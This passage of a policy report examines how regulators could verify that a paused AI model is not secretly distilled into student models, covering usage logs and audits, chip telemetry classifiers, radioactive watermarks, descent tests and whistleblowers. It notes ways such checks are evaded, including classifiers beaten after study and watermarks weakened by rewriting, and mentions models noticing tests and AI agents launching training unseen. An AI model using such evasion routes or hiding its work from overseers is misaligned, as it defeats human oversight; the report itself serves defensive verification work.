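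Putting a company on the Entity List might not cut off its access to a paused model. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat API answers as items subject to export controls, so American companies might still be free to serve a listed customer. CNAS recommends that the president forbid this by emergency order. The order would impose full sanctions on the resellers first, and on the Chinese developers only if they kept copying.

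A milder House bill from October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson notes that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary exchange among open models. Drafters of a pause rule could borrow that definition, but would have to extend it to competitors in other countries and to copying that the paused model's owner allows.

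## Verify that no forbidden distillation takes place

Controls on customers do not restrict the paused model's own developer, which holds the weights and can run them at any time. An inspector has to tell forbidden work from permitted work, and the two look alike on the chips because the paused model processes tokens the same way whether it is answering a customer or writing a worked solution for a student model.

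The student's run looks different because it is training, but it may be very small. At 40% utilization, eight H100s could train the small hacking model from the earlier example in about 22 days. A job of that size is easy to overlook in a company with 100,000 chips. But the inspector knows which model is paused, so the inspection should start with the records of what that model did.

### Logs of the paused model's use

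Larsen and Dean call their system of logs and audits Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. For each batch of inference, the workload log also records the number of tokens and includes a transcript, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep transcripts. Another field, "Feeds into training?", marks output that the company uses to train a model.

The company then sorts the entries into capabilities work and other work, using AI and human reviewers. Every two weeks or so it publishes each category's share of compute, its estimated error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it classed as other work. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

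Customer traffic that the company later trains on has its own category. In one example, the company uses 19% of its compute on customer requests that it doesn't train on and 2% on requests that it does. Under this reference's model clause, the second figure should be zero for the paused model from the cut-off date onward. But a company may decide to train on an answer months after logging it, so each training job also has to list the log entries it drew on.

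According to Lifland, the auditor must confirm that the company used the visible compute as it claims and that it has no hidden compute. MIRI summarizes two 2026 papers that could help. One shows that an auditor who knows a developer's exact set-up can rerun a logged request and get identical output, which would confirm that the named model wrote the logged text. The other proposes a device that records a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a facility, so that an auditor can later demand the original data and check that it matches. The device would miss training data that stays in the building where the student trains, but it would register the student's weights if they left.

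Larsen and Dean think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even against a company that is trying to cheat, though they say they are not very confident in any single detail. If the 6% refers to total compute, a company with 100,000 chips could have 6,000 unaccounted for, enough to generate all the data for the worked run in about two months. A clean disclosure is therefore good evidence that a company has not diverted a large amount of compute, but only weak evidence against a small diversion.

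A false alarm at this stage usually means some lost staff time and privacy, because the auditor has to read transcripts to settle it. It does more harm when the customer had a no-retention agreement, since the company then has no transcript to prove its innocence.

### Matching tokens to declared uses

Suppose the paused model, with 400 billion active parameters, runs on 20,000 H100s for one two-week period. At 10% utilization, each chip can write

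10<sup>14</sup> / (2 × 4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) = 125 tokens per second

so the auditor expects about 3.0 trillion tokens in total. The company's log shows 2.9 trillion, which is close enough to suggest that no large block of output is missing. The auditor next compares the log with records kept by other departments.

| Declared use | Record to compare | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Invoices and subscriptions | 2.30 trillion |
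| Tests for dangers | Test reports | 0.06 trillion |
| Other tasks the regulator named | Task records | 0.04 trillion |
| Total of declared uses | | 2.40 trillion |
| Total in the log | | 2.90 trillion |
| Unexplained | | 0.50 trillion |

The auditor sorts the unexplained 500 billion tokens by account. Failed and repeated requests explain 350 billion, and free trials explain 120 billion. The last 30 billion come from one internal account that had the model attempt the same few thousand programming problems many times.

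That is more than the 20 billion tokens used to train the specialist, and a developer would sample many answers to each problem to collect good solutions. Evaluators do the same to measure hacking skill, so the pattern doesn't prove distillation. The auditor should ask for the test report and find out where the answers went. If no report exists and the answers are in a folder that a training job has read, the developer needs to explain the breach.

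The customer row also needs checking. If the company trained on the same proportion of customer traffic as in Larsen and Dean's example, about 220 billion of the 2.3 trillion tokens would be training data, even though they are all listed under a permitted use.

The method is too coarse to detect the smallest distillation runs. If utilization was 9% instead of 10%, the expected total would fall by 300 billion tokens, enough to train 15 specialists. The eight million tokens that greatly improved a student model's mathematics would be less than three millionths of this log.

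### Records of the training data

An inspector can also start from the student model and check what it was trained on. The draft halt agreement by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors supervised access to all the code and data for any training run large enough to need approval. Inspectors read the material at the training site or through a secure channel, the developer logs what they open, and they may not take storage devices away.

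This is strong evidence about the data the developer presents, but it doesn't show that the developer trained only on that data. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reviews 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research and notes that methods for proving which data produced a given model still need work. Until they are ready, an inspector can rerun a short stretch of training from one saved version of the student and check whether it produces the next saved version.

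Scher also suggests limiting which models may generate synthetic data and checking the training set with software that detects AI-written text. The software's results are a poor basis for an accusation. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written pages, a training set with a billion of them would produce 10 million false alarms. Many of the correctly flagged pages would also come from ordinary web crawls, which the model clause exempts.

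Verification must also establish when output was generated, because the clause treats output from before the announcement more leniently. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's software code, and the same technique would work for data. If developers had to register a fingerprint of every stored archive when the pause began, they could not later pass off new answers as old ones. However, an honest developer that forgot to register an archive could no longer use it.

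The European Union relies on the public training-data summaries described earlier. *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that a provider must also describe the training origins of any models that wrote its synthetic data, and report any use of data from users' interactions with its models. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to check compliance and order corrections, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

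A summary that names the paused model would give an inspector a lead. But the Commission doesn't audit the content of the data, and it acts on complaints or alerts from its scientific panel. Providers may describe smaller datasets in aggregate, and they update a summary every six months, or sooner if a change is material. A student model kept inside the company might not appear in any summary.

### Chip telemetry

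Telemetry means readings a chip reports about its own operation, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. They trained a classifier to separate AI training from everything else, including inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining.

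The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference because of the backward pass, which gives the classifier a physical basis.

Rahman and Tajdari also ran five rounds in which they disguised training and then improved the classifier in response. The improved classifier detected at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips when the disguises were new to it. The rate fell to between 43% and 87% when the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Their largest machines had eight chips, about as many as the specialist needs, so the results apply more to small student runs than to clusters of thousands of chips.

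In verifying a pause, telemetry can confirm that a cluster declared for customer service isn't training a student, but it can't show what the paused model is writing or why. The classifier doesn't use text, data or weights, which makes it acceptable to companies with secrets to protect, but it would correctly label all 37 days of data generation in the worked run as inference. On-policy distillation would look much the same on the teacher's chips, since the teacher only scores text. The student's chips would show training, but not whose outputs the student was learning from.

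At the reported error rate, a facility with 100,000 chips that were all serving customers would have about 3,000 of them wrongly flagged at any moment. The classifier gives a probability, so the regulator can choose how high it must be before the inspector acts. A higher threshold interrupts fewer honest customers but misses more training. The inspector can first compare the flagged chips with the workload log, which takes little effort, and visit only if the two don't match.

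The readings are also only as reliable as the hardware that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari assume counters that the owner can't tamper with, a signed channel to the inspector and protected monitoring software, and they leave building these to hardware engineers. Chips outside the monitoring system are a larger gap. Another paper in MIRI's summary estimates that less than $4 billion of hardware, divided among sites too small to trigger monitoring, could train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is far more compute than a student model needs.

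### Watermarks that survive training

If the logs and records are incomplete, the inspector can test the finished student. The most direct evidence is a watermark that the teacher's owner put into the teacher's answers in advance. For each new token, a secret key and the last few tokens select half of the vocabulary as "green", and the teacher slightly favors green tokens. Readers don't notice this, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

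*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up the watermark's preference for green tokens. It also found that in the most realistic settings, training on another model's text is difficult to detect if that text has no watermark. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes how to test for the preference. The examiner feeds watermarked text to the suspect model, records its top prediction at each position, and calculates the share g of those predictions that are green. The examiner has to remove repeated phrases first, because a model may copy a green token from earlier in the passage.

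A model that never met the watermark should score about one half. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give an upper limit on the probability that such a model scores g or more by chance over n positions:

p = exp(−2n(g − ½)²)

A green share of 52% means little over 1,000 positions, where p is 0.45. Over 10,000 positions, p is 0.0003.

Xu and colleagues also designed a mark that students learn more readily. An ordinary watermark raises all green tokens equally, including unlikely ones that a student will seldom write. Theirs uses a small stand-in for the unknown student and changes the teacher's score for token t in proportion to

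Δ<sub>t</sub> = q<sub>t</sub> · (1<sub>green</sub>(t) − G)

where q<sub>t</sub> is the stand-in's probability for the token, 1<sub>green</sub>(t) is 1 for a green token and 0 otherwise, and G is the stand-in's total probability for green tokens. The largest increases therefore go to green tokens that the student was already likely to write.

In the hardest setting, the examiner could see only the student's answers, and the student came from a different family than the stand-in. The examiner identified 55% of the marked students using the new mark and 24% using the ordinary watermark, with no false alarms among 100 unmarked students. With a sample that small, the actual false-alarm rate could still be about 3%.

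At those strengths, the marks lowered the teacher's score on a set of school arithmetic problems to about two thirds, compared with about 80% under a lighter mark. Few paying customers would accept that, so a company might mark only the answers it gives to suspected copiers. But detection weakens as marked answers become a smaller part of the student's data.

A watermark works better against customers than against the paused model's developer, which can turn it off when it uses the model itself. To prevent this, the regulator would have to hold the key and check that every copy of the model applies the watermark. Even then, a watermark in the text doesn't carry over to probabilities or grades, and another model may weaken it by rewriting the text.

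A positive result is good evidence that marked text reached the student, but not that anyone broke the rule. The student may have learned from marked answers in a general web crawl. A regulator should therefore check the data records before stopping or deleting a model, because a lawful developer could otherwise lose months of work.

### Statistical tests of descent

Other tests need no watermark. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier model from the same line, which they call the reference. The examiner collects answers from several possible teachers and measures how well the student and the reference each predict them. For each teacher's answer,

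score = loss of the reference − loss of the student

where the loss is the usual next-token loss. The teacher with the highest average score is the likeliest source.

Suppose the reference has a loss of 1.60 on the paused model's answers and the student has 1.10. On another model's answers, the reference has 1.00 and the student 0.85. The student improves on the reference by 0.50 on the paused model's answers but by 0.15 on the other model's, which suggests that the paused model was its teacher. The student's loss is lower on the other model's answers only because they are easier to predict.

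The method identified the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues had trained. It also identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it. In one test, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. Distillation runs too small to show up in compute logs may therefore still leave a trace in the student.

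An inspector usually has to answer the harder question of whether the student learned from any model on the list. Under this method, the answer is yes when the top candidate leads the second by more than a set margin. Rawat and colleagues tested this with the true teacher on the list and with it removed. They counted a false alarm if the method confidently identified a wrong teacher after the removal.

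| Students tested | Correct by margin alone | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Their own students, teacher used in setting the margin | 63 of 76 | 0 of 19 |
| Their own students, teacher not used in setting the margin | 46 of 76 | 5 of 19 |
| Public students of R1, teacher used in setting the margin | 26 of 28 | 0 of 7 |

At the middle row's rate, testing 100 students of lawful teachers would produce about 26 false accusations. Under a pause, the inspector can avoid that row because the teacher is known. If the rule exempts such work, the inspector can train a few small students on the paused model's answers and use them to set the margin. Even then, zero false alarms in 19 could reflect a true rate as high as 15%.

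The test works poorly for some teachers. It detected only one of seven students of a Llama model that doesn't write out its reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used R1's final answers without its reasoning, the test never identified R1. A regulator can require the paused model's developer to supply the full reasoning, which outside investigators usually can't get. The examiner also needs token probabilities from the student and the reference, so the developer has to cooperate or publish the weights.

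All the students in the table had learned from some teacher, so the figures don't show how often the test would wrongly flag a model that had no teacher. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, includes such models in its method. It trains one group of models on the teacher's outputs and another on reference answers without the teacher, then checks which group the suspect model resembles. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a test that needs the student's weights but neither the teacher's weights nor the training data. Rawat and colleagues note that such work has mainly concerned image models.

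Some teacher models also have quirks that an examiner can look for in a suspected student. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual text characters more often than other models, and the same trait appeared in four students of o1. But three of nine models that had probably never been trained on o1's outputs also showed a smaller but statistically significant trace of it. A court or regulator should therefore consider the size of an effect as well as its statistical significance.

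No test of descent can establish when the teacher wrote the text, so a student that learned lawfully from answers written before the cut-off would look the same as one that learned from later answers. The experiments also don't show whether the test can distinguish a paused model from its unpaused predecessor, which may write in nearly the same way. Rawat and colleagues studied students with one teacher in the last stage of training and left the study of rewritten data for later work. A positive result can justify a search of the developer's records but is too weak to justify a penalty by itself.

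The same applies to a student that scores much higher than its developer predicted. Scher considers unexplained gains a reason to investigate, because researchers can't yet reliably predict what a given amount of compute and data will produce, and models increasingly notice when someone is testing them.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Someone usually knows why the company made a dataset, so inspectors can use interviews to establish its purpose, which they can't learn from chips or weights. A whistleblower may also report a project that inspectors had no reason to look for. Scher rates whistleblowers among the most effective ways to find secret projects, and they require no new technology.

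Both have precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. For an international agreement, Scher also suggests anonymous reporting channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

Companies could also have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden work is under way. This is cheap and makes lying riskier for each signatory, but Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary. For a pause, the signatories should include someone who runs the paused model and someone who assembles training data, since a forbidden run needs both.

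People can report only what they know, and an engineer may receive a folder of worked solutions without learning which model wrote them. An accusation can also be mistaken or malicious, and an investigation may damage a career even if it finds nothing. Scher warns that governments could misuse investigative powers for political repression. Inspectors should check a report against the logs before they name anyone.

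A distillation run needs few people, and may soon need almost none. If an AI agent collects the answers and starts the training job, there might be no employee who knows enough to report it. Larsen and Dean's log would record which agent started each research job, so an inspector could trace the job to that agent and read its instructions, if the company has kept them.
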